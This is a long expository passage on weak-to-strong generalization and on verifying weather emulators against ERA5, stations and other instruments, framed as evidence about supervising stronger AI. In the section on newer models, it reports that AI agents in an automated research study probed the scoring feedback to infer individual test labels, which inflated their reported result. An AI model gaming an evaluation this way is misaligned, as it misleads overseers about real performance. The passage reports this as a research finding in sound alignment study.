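A teacher's errors may also concentrate in one kind of case. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background and then fail on a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out how this affects a student. Let a be the share of unusual cases in the teacher's training data and b their share in the student's. If the student has plenty of labels, represents the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's, and faces a test with equal numbers of usual and unusual cases, the errors are proportional to

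- teacher: p + (0.5 − a)² m
- student: 1 + (b − a)² m.

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of group-related features the teacher uses, and m measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. With p = 2, m = 20 and a = 0.4, the teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its data contain the same share of unusual cases, 40%. If they contain only 10%, its error is 2.8, and more labels would not reduce it.

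The researchers also trained pairs of image models on four datasets. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the average gain was positive on every dataset if the student's data were equally unbalanced. The gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced, although balanced data normally help. This is plausibly because the teacher labels unusual images badly, so a balanced set contains more of its mistakes. Emulator developers who gave extra weight to violent storms could run a similar risk, because ERA5 represents such storms poorly. Liu and colleagues partly offset this decline by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, which improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

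Using a student's confidence in this way assumes that its confident answers are usually right. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that rely on what a language model already represents, either without labels or with correct labels for an easier task. One test used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two at random, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong fine-tuning, but its confidence loss is closely related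 to some of these methods. It could fail in the same way without anyone noticing, since people would use it where they have no correct labels.

A student also can't supply a concept it doesn't have. In one test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know this preference, and a method that used no labels did no better than chance.

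### Tests with newer models

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same protocol with newer models, a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

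The agents never saw the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. They used these scores to choose among methods and random starting points. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. Part of the 0.97 may therefore come from this feedback, which relied on correct labels that real supervisors of a superhuman model would not have.

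The best method also worked on new datasets of mathematics and programming problems, so the agents had found more than tricks for one test set. Another method worked on mathematics but not on programming, where the student's answers before training were much weaker. A third method, tried on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, produced an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, but for now the large gains on small models are weak evidence that the methods would help large ones.

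*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers still generally perform worse than models trained on correct labels. It adds that confident but wrong labels are most harmful when the test cases differ from the training data.

### How the weather case differs

Burns and colleagues expect the teacher to draw out what the student already learned in pretraining. This may make their results too optimistic, because GPT-4's training text probably contained human answers to similar questions. The DINO experiment avoids this problem, since DINO was trained without image labels, and the student still improved on its teacher. GraphCast has no comparable knowledge from outside ERA5, so any advantage has to come from combining many days of data and from the form of the network. In this respect it resembles the chess networks, which learned only from the games of weaker players.

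In the language experiments, teacher and student read the same question, and the teacher's only advantage over the student is its earlier training on correct labels. ERA5 has a much larger advantage because it uses later measurements. Human supervisors are in between. They may understand a program less well than the AI that wrote it, but they know what they wanted it to do, and the AI may be able to learn that only from them, as with the poems about the sun.

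The language-model teachers make mostly systematic errors, while ERA5 has both systematic and random ones. Its random errors resemble the chess players' varied blunders. Its persistent biases appear in both the emulator's input and its target. This is uncomfortably similar to the experiment that put the teacher's answer into the question, where the gain almost vanished. The parallel is imperfect, because the emulator's input contains only the persistent part of the error, not the whole target.

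Outside the laboratory, supervisors of a superhuman AI would have few or no correct labels for the hardest questions. Meteorologists also lack a complete record of the atmosphere's true state, but they receive new measurements every day. Although few of these measurements are independent of the reanalysis, they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast.

### Weather as evidence about supervising stronger AI

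The weather case is worth taking seriously partly because nobody designed ERA5 as a teacher for an experiment. Its errors come from real instruments and compromises, and forecasting centres rely on the emulators trained on it in daily operations. The language experiments may also understate the danger of students copying their teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models, trained on vast amounts of human text, will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas their own students had trouble imitating a smaller model. Weather emulators can easily learn their teacher's errors, as HourGlass did with the jumps between assimilation windows.

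However, ERA5 is probably not a weak supervisor where the atmosphere is well observed. An emulator's output also doesn't influence ERA5, whereas a language model's output can persuade the people who judge it. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. Human mistakes may also differ from those of small models. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) therefore used both small language models and people working under time pressure as unreliable supervisors, which is a more direct test than weather can offer.

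On balance, weather emulators are better evidence about copying than about hidden knowledge. An emulator closer to the truth than ERA5 would confirm that averaging can work on a very large scale, but it would be weak evidence about whether a superhuman AI would reveal what it knows. An emulator that keeps reproducing one of ERA5's biases, despite decades of data, would be more relevant.

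## How to compare student and teacher when the truth is unknown

Comparing an emulator with ERA5 can never show that the emulator has surpassed it, because ERA5 scores perfectly against itself. Using a different analysis as the reference does not help much, because the result then depends on which analysis the emulator learned from.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that the ranking of models changed with the dataset used to score them. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of IFS forecasts with slightly different starting states, with two Google models fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2. When scored against those analyses, WeatherGen was 21% better than the IFS ensemble at predicting heat records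 three days ahead in 2022, and WeatherNext 2 was 24% better. When scored against ERA5, the IFS ensemble beat both models at the same lead time. In 2020, an earlier version of GenCast trained on ERA5 alone clearly beat the IFS when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against the operational analyses.

The two analyses often disagree on when heat records occurred. With each grid cell and time counted separately, ERA5 has 622,799 records for 2022 and the operational analyses have 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both.

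### Measurements as the reference

An instrument's readings contain errors too, but these need not affect the ranking of student and teacher. Either one's value minus the reading equals its own error minus the instrument's error, because the true value cancels. Squaring this difference and averaging over many readings gives what we can call the departure:

teacher's departure = T + I − 2 × cov(teacher, instrument)

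student's departure = S + I − 2 × cov(student, instrument).

Here T, S and I are the error variances of the teacher, the student and the instrument, and cov is the error covariance, the average product of two errors. Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, define both so that they include constant biases as well as random errors. If the instrument's errors are unrelated to those of the student and the teacher, both covariances are zero, and

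teacher's departure − student's departure = T − S.

Because the instrument's error variance has cancelled out, even a poor instrument is enough to rank the two correctly, given enough readings. With T = 1.0, S = 0.9 and I = 1.0, the departures are 2.0 for the teacher and 1.9 for the student, so the student is correctly ranked as more accurate.

The ranking can reverse if the teacher assimilated the same instrument, because the analysis then contains some of the instrument's error. If the covariance between the analysis error and the instrument error is 0.1, the teacher's departure falls to 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the teacher wrongly ranks ahead of the student. When an analysis is a weighted average of a background forecast and a reading, this covariance is the reading's weight multiplied by I, so a weight of 10% is enough in this example.

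The comparison becomes useless when the weight is larger. In the earlier thermometer example, the background and the reading had equal errors, so the best analysis lay halfway between them. If both error variances are 1.0, the analysis has an error variance of 0.5, and its mean squared departure from the reading is also 0.5. A student that always gave the true temperature would have a mean squared departure of 1.0, twice the teacher's.

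The student may also share some of the instrument's error. An emulator starts from ERA5 states that assimilated readings from the same thermometer hours earlier, so a lasting fault such as poor calibration can reach its forecast. If both covariances were 0.1, they would cancel and the student would win with a score of 1.7 against the teacher's 1.8. Usually the teacher's covariance is larger, because the analysis uses the reading from the moment being compared. When a student beats the teacher against an assimilated instrument, its real advantage is therefore usually larger than the measured one, and a student that loses may still be the more accurate of the two.

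Constant biases can mislead in either direction. If a type of thermometer reads 0.5 K too high in sunshine, a student that is also 0.5 K too warm will look better than it is, even if no one assimilated those thermometers' readings.

### Triple collocation

The departures show which product is more accurate but not how accurate either one is. (A product here is any set of values for the same quantity, including a forecast or a set of measurements.) Triple collocation estimates the error variances of three products from the differences between them. A closely related method, the three-cornered hat, goes back to work on atomic clocks in the 1970s. Write D for the mean squared difference between two products. If all three have unrelated errors, then

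S = ½ [D(student, teacher) + D(student, instrument) − D(teacher, instrument)],

and the formulas for T and I follow by exchanging the names. In the example, the three differences are 1.9, 1.9 and 2.0, so S = ½ (1.9 + 1.9 − 2.0) = 0.9, as it should be.

An emulator trained on ERA5 and initialized from it almost certainly shares some of its errors. The table shows the effect of a student–teacher error covariance of 0.6, alone and together with the teacher–instrument covariance of 0.1. In every row, the true error variances are 1.0 for the teacher, 0.9 for the student and 1.0 for the instrument.

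| Shared errors | Departure of teacher / student | Estimated variance of teacher / student / instrument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 0.9 / 1.0 |
| Student and teacher | 2.0 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 1.6 |
| Teacher and instrument | 1.8 / 1.9 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 0.9 |
| Both | 1.8 / 1.9 | 0.3 / 0.4 / 1.5 |

In the second row, triple collocation attributes the student and teacher's shared error to the instrument. Both look far more accurate than they are, but the estimated gap between them is still 0.1, because D(student, teacher) cancels and leaves only the difference between the two departures. For the same reason, triple collocation cannot correct a ranking that an assimilated instrument has reversed, and it adds nothing to the departures when judging whether a student has surpassed its teacher.

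Rieckh and Anthes measured these distortions in a simulation. They treated 1,460 humidity profiles from an older ECMWF reanalysis as the truth and added errors to make three artificial data sets, two of which had correlated errors. By their formulas, when that correlation is 0.45, the estimated error variances of the correlated pair are 67% and 40% of their true values, and the estimate for the third data set is a third too high. At a correlation of 0.71, one of the estimates reaches zero, and beyond that it is negative. A negative variance is obviously wrong, but the wrong estimates at moderate correlations still look plausible.

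*Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis* (2014) tested triple collocation at four densely instrumented watersheds, using two kinds of satellite data and a land-surface model. The method generally underestimated the true random errors of these products because the products shared errors.

An extreme case is applying the method to an observation, a background forecast and the analysis made from them. *The Relationship Between Two Methods for Estimating Uncertainties in Data Assimilation* shows that, under the usual assumptions of data assimilation, the estimate for the analysis equals the negative of its true error variance. In the thermometer example, the mean squared difference is 2.0 between the background and the reading, and 0.5 between the analysis and each of them. The estimate is therefore ½ (0.5 + 0.5 − 2.0) = −0.5, while the true error variance is 0.5.

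### More products and other assumptions

Additional instruments can reveal some of the shared errors, but never all of them. Vogel and Ménard (2023) show in *How far can the statistical error estimation problem be closed* that k datasets give k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, but have k(k + 1)/2 error variances and covariances to estimate. The difference is always k, so each additional dataset requires one more assumption.

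With a student, a teacher and two instruments, there are six pairwise differences but ten unknowns: four error variances and six error covariances. Suppose the first instrument is a thermometer that the teacher assimilated, and the second instrument's errors are independent of all the others. If the student's errors are also unrelated to the thermometer's, we can calculate all four error variances, the error that student and teacher share, and the error that teacher and thermometer share. But we could have ranked student and teacher with the second instrument alone, so the extra calculation is useful mainly for measuring how much error the student inherited from the teacher.

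Agreement between different combinations of products is only limited evidence that the error estimates are correct. *Estimating observation and model error variances using multiple data sets* (Anthes and Rieckh, 2018) applied the three-cornered hat to weather balloons, satellite radio occultation (which measures how the atmosphere bends radio signals), a reanalysis and an American forecast model. Different combinations gave similar results at four balloon stations. This suggests that random fluctuations had little effect on the results, but an error common to several of the products could affect every combination in a similar way.

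The method in *Triple Collocation Analysis for Two Error-Correlated Datasets* (González-Gambau, Turiel and colleagues, 2020) needs only one independent product but requires stronger assumptions. It uses the variances of the products themselves as well as the differences between them. If errors are unrelated to the true signal and all products are on the same scale, the covariance between the independent product and either of the others equals the variance of the true signal. Suppose this covariance is 4.0, and the teacher's and student's values have variances of 5.0 and 4.9 and a covariance of 4.6. Subtracting 4.0 from each gives error variances of 1.0 for the teacher and 0.9 for the student, and a covariance of 0.6 between their errors.

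One test of the method was much like comparing a student with its teacher. It compared two products from the same satellite, one with ordinary processing and one with a new technique for removing radio interference, using independent measurements from a second satellite. The new processing reduced the error at 80% of the points on the map.

A weather emulator is less suited to this method because it smooths its output. If it predicts only 80% of each temperature anomaly, for example, its errors depend on the true signal. Researchers can rescale the output before applying the formulas, but then they are evaluating a corrected emulator instead of the one forecasters would use.

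### Representativeness error

ERA5 and an emulator give grid-box averages rather than values at a point, so even a perfect instrument's reading can differ from the true grid-box average. This difference, called representativeness error, counts as part of the instrument's error. If it varies at random and neither product can represent it, it cancels in the difference between their departures.

Observation error still makes the difference in mean squared error between student and teacher harder to detect. Suppose all errors are normally distributed, the student's and teacher's error variances are 0.9 and 1.0, and their covariance is 0.6. If the instrument's error variance is 1.0, it takes about 2,000 independent readings before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If representativeness error raises that variance to 3.0, it takes more than 4,000. Readings from neighbouring stations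 or successive hours are not independent, so more are needed in practice.

A constant difference between a station and the average of its grid box can reverse the ranking of two products. If a valley station is always 2 K warmer than the grid-box average, a product that gives the correct average has a squared departure of 4 K², while one that is 1 K too warm has a squared departure of 1 K². Subtracting each product's average difference from the station solves this, but it also removes any constant bias in the products, which may be the error the student inherited from the teacher.

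Differences in resolution raise a further problem. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) points out that three sources of data never resolve exactly the same scales, so at least two of them should have related errors. If a coastal station and a detailed emulator both register a sea breeze that ERA5's coarser grid smooths out, triple collocation treats the breeze as their shared error. The breeze is an error if we define the truth as an average over a box 31 km wide, but not if we define it as the local weather.

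This helps to explain the contradictory results for heat records over mountains. The operational analyses, with grid points 9 km apart, contain temperature differences between peaks and valleys that ERA5 lacks. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 reproduce these differences, and they lose most of their advantage in mountainous areas when ERA5 is the reference. Wessel and colleagues consider the operational analyses more reliable, partly because of their resolution.

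### The reward for smooth fields

Squared error favours smooth fields even when every grid box has a perfect instrument. If a shower drops 10 mm of rain in only one of ten grid boxes, a teacher that puts the shower in a neighbouring box has squared errors of 100 in two boxes, or 200 in total. A student that predicts no rain anywhere has a total of 100, and one that predicts 1 mm everywhere has 81 + 9 = 90.

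Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023), in *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, found this effect in real data. They trained a version of FourCastNet, an early emulator, and compared its forecasts for 2020 with measurements. For six-hourly rainfall in North America, its error was much lower than that of ERA5, the data it had learned from, but a forecast of no rain at any time had an even lower error. The emulator's lower error is therefore weak evidence that the student surpassed its teacher. Ramavajjala and Mitra think FourCastNet probably predicted too little rain, which lowered its error.

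A lower squared error still helps someone who needs the best single number, but it does not show that the emulator's output contains more information about the weather or looks like a possible state of the atmosphere.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) try to measure how informative a forecast is, regardless of how much it smooths. For each grid point and lead time, they convert every forecast value into a probability distribution, based on what happened when the model made similar forecasts. The only constraint is that a higher forecast may never make high outcomes less likely. They then score these distributions. Shrinking all of a model's anomalies by a fifth does not change its score, because the order of its forecasts stays the same.

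By this measure, the emulators GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than the IFS about extreme weather in most cases, so smoothing can't explain all of their advantage. The main comparison used ERA5 as the reference. The method could also compare a student with its teacher, using station measurements as the reference. This could show which is more informative about the local weather, but not which is closer to the truth, because the method corrects constant biases as well as smoothing.

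### Scores that allow for observation error

When two products each give a single value, the instrument's error adds the same amount to both departures. This is not true of ensembles, which also express how uncertain they are. Forecasters evaluate ensembles with proper scores, for which no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. But when observations contain errors, these scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth (Ferro, 2017, *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*).

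This matters for generative emulators, such as the student in the earlier temperature example, whose spread was 1.28 K instead of the correct 0.8 K. If a thermometer has a random error of 1.0 K, as that student's targets did, its readings also have a spread of 1.28 K around the best forecast, so the student's spread looks correct when checked against them.

The logarithmic score makes this concrete. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an observation y, it is

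log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

apart from a constant, and lower is better. The student with a spread of 1.28 K gets an average score of 0.75, while a forecast with the correct spread of 0.8 K gets 1.06. Ferro's correction, which Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, write out for this score, subtracts the variance of the observation error from (y − μ)². The average then equals the score that the forecast would have received against the truth. In the example, the student now gets 0.44 and the correct forecast 0.28, so the ranking is right.

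Bessac and Naveau propose an alternative that first estimates the truth from each observation. Suppose true temperatures vary around their normal value with a variance of 4.0, and the observation error has a variance of 1.0. A reading 3 K above normal then suggests a true value about 2.4 K above normal, with a remaining variance of 0.8. They average the forecast's score over the true values that are plausible given the reading. For a month of hourly wind measurements at a station in Wisconsin, they calculated that a weather model's logarithmic score should have been 1.76. The usual method gave 1.97, and theirs gave 1.81.

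Both corrections require knowing the size of the observation error, and Bessac and Naveau's also requires knowing the distribution of the true values. Using the right error size is especially important when forecasts are scored against measurements from different instruments. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns that a score that is proper for noisy observations can still rank forecasts wrongly if the observations have different noise levels. Ferro's score avoids this because its average is the same at any noise level.

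Neither correction solves the problem of assimilated instruments, because the simple versions assume that the observation error is unrelated to the forecast. Wessel and colleagues used an extended version of Ferro's method, in which the error rate may depend on the forecast. They treated ERA5 as the truth and the operational analyses as imperfect observations that sometimes miss a heat extreme or report a false one, and then swapped the two. After the correction, the Google models beat the IFS in both cases. This makes their advantage more credible, but ECMWF produces both analyses with versions of the IFS, and the method can't detect an error that they share.

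### Partial correlations

An emulator that is less accurate than ERA5 overall may still contain information that ERA5 lacks. Wahl (2026), in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models*, proposes a way to look for it. Because ERA5 has known errors, Wahl expects an emulator trained on it to show similar errors when compared with station observations. Errors larger than ERA5's suggest that the emulator has not learned ERA5 well, while smaller ones raise the question of where the extra information came from.

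The method comes from Glowienka-Hense, Hense and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing forecast systems with multiple correlation decomposition based on partial correlation*. It divides the variance that two products explain in the observations into a part that both explain and a part that only one explains. Let the correlations be p between student and station, q between teacher and station, and r between student and teacher. The student's added value, the share of the station's variance that it explains beyond what the teacher explains, is

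(p − qr)² / (1 − r²).

Swapping p and q gives the teacher's added value. Suppose p = 0.88, q = 0.90 and r = 0.95. Together, the two products explain 81.6% of the variance at the station, made up of 76.8% that both explain, 4.2% that only the teacher explains and 0.6% that only the student explains. ERA5 is the better product here, but combining the two would be slightly better still.

An added value above zero is thus a much weaker result than surpassing the teacher. To surpass the teacher in correlation, the student needs a larger added value than the teacher's. Even a positive added value could come entirely from ERA5. The emulator starts from earlier ERA5 states and was trained on decades of others, so it may be using past data that the analysis did not weight well.

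Glowienka-Hense and colleagues also calculate how much variance the two products share with each other but not with the observations. In the example, this is 13% of the student's variance. It would include inherited error, so it is useful for studying what an emulator copies. It would also include representativeness error, because both products describe a grid-box average that differs from what a single station measures. All of these quantities are based on correlations, so constant biases and the strength of the anomalies do not affect them.

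### Withheld observations

The most direct way to make an instrument independent is to leave it out of the assimilation. Vogel and Ménard cite several studies that estimated analysis errors from withheld observations. A centre could, for example, withhold every tenth station from its assimilation system, then compare both the analysis and an emulator with those stations. The covariance between teacher and instrument that reversed the ranking would then be close to zero.

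Removing observations also makes the teacher slightly worse, so if the student does only slightly better, the full analysis might still be better than the student. For a strict test, the centre would have to withhold the same stations from the emulator's starting states and training data, because a station with a lasting fault could have influenced decades of targets. The centre would therefore have to repeat much of the reanalysis and retrain the emulator. If all weather balloons of one type have the same bias, the withheld balloons share it with the ones the system used.

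ERA5 already leaves out some measurements, such as those from land wind stations, wave buoys and most rain gauges. These are useful for testing whether an emulator has surpassed ERA5, but mostly for variables that ERA5 constrains weakly. Beating ERA5 on rainfall or wind over land would not show that the emulator is also more accurate for upper-air temperatures.

### Forecasts from competing starting states

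One can compare two estimates of the atmosphere by starting a forecast from each and seeing which forecast is better later, instead of comparing the estimates with measurements from the same moment. For example, a forecasting centre could take ERA5's state for midnight and an emulator's forecast for midnight, run the same model from each, and compare the results with measurements from two or three days later. Neither starting state depends on those measurements.

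The difference between student and teacher can be easier to see after errors grow during a forecast. Suppose the teacher's starting state has an error variance of 1.0, the student's has 0.9, and both are compared with an instrument whose error variance is 1.0. The variances of their departures from the instrument start at 2.0 and 1.9, a gap of 5% of the teacher's value. If the starting errors double twice, their variances grow by a factor of 16, and if the model adds an unrelated error variance of 5.0, the totals become 16 + 5 + 1 = 22.0 and 14.4 + 5 + 1 = 20.4. The gap is now about 7%. Much later, both forecasts lose their skill and the gap disappears.

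Glowienka-Hense and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for climate forecasts several years ahead. Two versions of a German forecasting system used the same climate model but different estimates of the ocean's starting state. The first pulled the model's ocean towards an existing reanalysis, while the second assimilated temperature and salinity measurements directly. In predictions for the second to fifth year, the second version explained more than 20% additional variance in surface temperature over parts of the North Atlantic, Africa and the Pacific. Ramavajjala and Mitra saw a similar effect in FourCastNet, whose forecasts became noticeably worse within two days when they started it from a coarser version of ERA5.

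However, a better forecast does not always mean a better starting state. The adjusted starting states that Vonich and Hakim tested helped GraphCast much more than Pangu-Weather, probably because the starting error was related to GraphCast's own error. A convincing test would therefore use several forecast models, including at least one that had no part in producing either state. The IFS, for example, may forecast well from ERA5 partly because an earlier version of it was used to produce ERA5.

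The test can also understate an emulator's accuracy. The emulator's smooth output may be closer to the truth on average but lack the small-scale detail that a physics-based model needs at the start, and the forecast may be worse while that detail develops again. The test does not work for every variable either. A physics-based forecast does not start from past rainfall, so an emulator could be far better than ERA5 at estimating last night's rain without improving tomorrow's forecast.

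## AI weather models compared with stations and other instruments

Researchers who compare AI forecasts with measurements mostly want to know which forecast is best. To learn whether a model has surpassed ERA5, the data it was trained on, they also have to score ERA5 on the same measurements, and few do. Most studies that include this score cover weather near the ground, where local terrain strongly affects the readings.

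### Seven models over India

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven AI models over India: FourCastNet, FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, AIFS and GenCast. All of them started from ERA5. The researchers compared forecasts for 2022, up to 15 days ahead, with ERA5 and with temperature and wind readings from 458 weather stations. The average absolute error was 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5.

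That gap could arise even if the models inherited no error from ERA5. Suppose a forecast typically differs from ERA5 by 1.5 K, and ERA5 differs from a station by an unrelated 1.2 K. The forecast then differs from the station by √(1.5² + 1.2²) = 1.92 K, which is 28% more than it differs from ERA5. The gap would be 28% whether the station is right and the forecast has inherited a 1.2 K error from ERA5, or ERA5 has the correct average for the grid box and the 1.2 K comes from the thermometer and its surroundings.

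Long time steps can also widen the gap. During a heatwave in Delhi in May 2022, AIFS underestimated the highest temperatures by 5 K because its six-hourly steps missed the afternoon peak.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the gap grew with lead time. At 15 days, the errors against the stations were about twice those against ERA5. A fixed mismatch between ERA5 and the stations would make the gap shrink as forecast errors grew. If the forecast's difference from ERA5 in the example grew to 3.0 K, its difference from the station would be 3.23 K, only 8% more. Something else must contribute, perhaps forecasts drifting further in the direction in which ERA5 already differs from the stations.

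The dataset each model matched most closely is better evidence of imitation. Most of the models agreed best with ERA5, but Aurora, which had trained on sixteen datasets from several sources, agreed best with HRES. GraphCast, fine-tuned on HRES data, agreed best with ERA5 up to a day ahead and with HRES after that. All the forecasts started from ERA5, so these differences probably come from the training targets.

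### Rainfall and clouds during the monsoon

Only GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast predict rainfall. Gupta and colleagues compared their day-ahead forecasts with Indian rain gauges from late May to early October in 2022 and 2024. The forecasts correlated better with ERA5's rainfall than with the gauges, although ERA5 assimilates no rainfall data from India. The models may have learned the IFS's rainfall from ERA5. Unreliable gauges could also explain the result, since even two perfect products would correlate less well with noisy gauges than with each other. The forecasts predicted slightly more rain than the gauges recorded, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gauges miss some rain because of wind, splashing and gaps in the network.

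The distribution of daily rainfall amounts is more informative. The models predicted light rain more often than the gauges recorded it, and moderate or heavy rain less often, and their distributions closely matched ERA5's. Smoothing could also produce this pattern in GraphCast and AIFS, which were trained with squared error, and GraphCast did underestimate heavy rain more than AIFS. Smoothing is a less likely explanation for GenCast, whose forecasts keep their fine detail, so its shortage of heavy rain is more likely to be an error inherited from ERA5.

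AIFS was the only model that predicted cloud cover. Gupta and colleagues compared its predictions with data from the Indian satellite INSAT-3DS for about two months in 2024 and 2025. The patterns agreed well, with the largest errors at midday, especially over northern India. An algorithm infers the satellite's cloud cover values from the pressure, thickness and brightness of the cloud tops, so some of the disagreement may come from the algorithm. The satellite data also don't separate low clouds from the higher clouds above them, so the researchers went back to ERA5 as the reference for each cloud layer.

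### Wind forecasts scored alongside ERA5

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) scored both forecasts and ERA5 against 10-metre wind speeds measured at 12 stations from 2016 to 2022. ERA5 does not assimilate wind measurements made over land, so the station readings are independent of it. GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained on ERA5, started from the ERA5 state at midnight UTC each day and ran for 72 hours. The researchers scored these forecasts and those from HRES at six-hour intervals. They also scored CARRA1, a regional Arctic reanalysis with grid points 2.5 km apart.

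| Product | Error against stations (m/s) | Bias against stations (m/s) | Error against ERA5 (m/s) | Bias against ERA5 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARRA1 | 2.41 | −0.28 | – | – |
| ERA5 | 2.71 | −0.89 | – | – |
| HRES | 2.89 | −1.21 | 1.31 | −0.32 |
| GraphCast | 2.94 | −1.26 | 1.14 | −0.37 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2.96 | −0.85 | 1.24 | +0.04 |

ERA5 was closer to the stations than either model trained on it. Of the three forecasts, HRES had the largest error against ERA5 and the smallest against the stations, although the differences at the stations were small. FourCastNet 3 can produce many possible forecasts, but the study used a single one instead of their average, which probably raised its error.

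Most of GraphCast's wind bias was already in ERA5. ERA5's wind was on average 0.89 m/s weaker than the wind at the stations, and GraphCast's was another 0.37 m/s weaker, for a total bias of −1.26 m/s. FourCastNet 3 had almost exactly ERA5's bias. Much of ERA5's bias probably comes from its coarse grid, since CARRA1, which has more detailed terrain, has a bias of only −0.28 m/s. This bias counts as inherited error only if truth is defined as the local wind rather than the grid-box average.

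Squaring the errors gives a rough idea of whether GraphCast improved on ERA5 where the two disagreed. GraphCast's mean squared error at the stations was about 1.3 m²/s² higher than ERA5's (2.94² − 2.71²), and its mean squared difference from ERA5 was also about 1.3 m²/s² (1.14²). On balance, the disagreement therefore added in full to ERA5's error, whereas the misfit bound counts disagreement with the teacher as a gain. Part of the reason is that GraphCast's extra bias has the same sign as ERA5's. Apart from the biases, some of GraphCast's departures from ERA5 were in the right direction. HRES had a larger mean squared difference from ERA5, about 1.7 m²/s², but its mean squared error was only 1.0 m²/s² higher than ERA5's, so it corrected ERA5 more often than GraphCast did.

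These averages include forecasts up to three days ahead, by which time unpredictable weather has added a good deal of error. At six hours, all three forecasts had errors of roughly 2.7 to 2.8 m/s, about the same as ERA5's 2.71. This is the most favourable result for the emulators, but it is hard to interpret because the six-hour forecasts all describe 06 UTC, while ERA5's score covers four times of day. The emulators also had an advantage because their ERA5 starting state included later observations.

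A model can have a low error at one station without representing the local weather correctly. All three forecasts had their lowest errors at Bardufoss, a sheltered valley with weak winds. Chen and colleagues suspect that emulators with a coarse grid treat the valley as mountainous terrain with strong friction, and so predict weak winds for the wrong reason. When the measured wind was at least 10.8 m/s, all three forecasts were about 5 m/s too weak on average. That figure probably overstates the bias, because selecting only the strongest readings favors moments when a station was windier than its surroundings.

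Chen and colleagues also ran the emulators for earlier years, back to 2010. Neither was significantly more accurate in its training years than in later ones, which fits the argument that these networks are too small to memorise individual days.

Guk (2026), in *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, made the same three-way comparison at four low-lying stations. She used monthly averages of 10-metre wind from 2018 to 2020 and 24-hour GraphCast forecasts. Monthly averaging removes most of the unpredictable weather, leaving mainly persistent error. GraphCast stayed close to ERA5 at all four stations, while ERA5 differed substantially from the measurements.

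At three of the four stations, GraphCast was further from the measurements than ERA5. Guk suggests that GraphCast may amplify ERA5's errors, but chance could easily explain this result. If GraphCast were equally likely to be closer or further away at each station, it would be further away at three or more 31% of the time. The evidence is much clearer that GraphCast reproduces ERA5's persistent differences from the stations. Some of those differences may again come from the terrain, which channels cold air off the ice sheet on scales too small for the grid.

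### Temperature and wind in ECMWF's AIFS

ECMWF's own comparisons with stations and balloons mostly test whether AIFS forecasts better than the IFS. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) puts AIFS's advantage for 2-metre temperature at 10 to 15%. The IFS's temperature forecasts have improved by about 1% a year, so this is equivalent to a decade or more of progress.

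Karmouche, Pyrina and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying 2 m temperature forecasts in wintertime anticyclonic conditions*, traced part of this advantage to low clouds. In the winter of 2024/25, AIFS's midday temperature forecasts, made a day and a half ahead, had errors over 15% lower than the IFS's at European stations on flat ground. High pressure often brings low cloud to central Europe in winter, and the IFS predicted too little of it, so too much sunlight reached the ground in its forecasts. On 31 December 2024, the IFS forecasts were 2 to 5 °C too warm over southern Germany, while AIFS's were within 2 °C of the observations.

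Karmouche and colleagues attribute AIFS's advantage partly to its training on ERA5 temperatures, which had already been corrected using station readings. For the same reason, these stations would be a poor test of whether AIFS has surpassed ERA5. Haiden reports that, at short lead times, AIFS's temperature forecasts improved near the ground but not at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. This suggests the early advantage comes from the surface data rather than from better predictions of the airflow.

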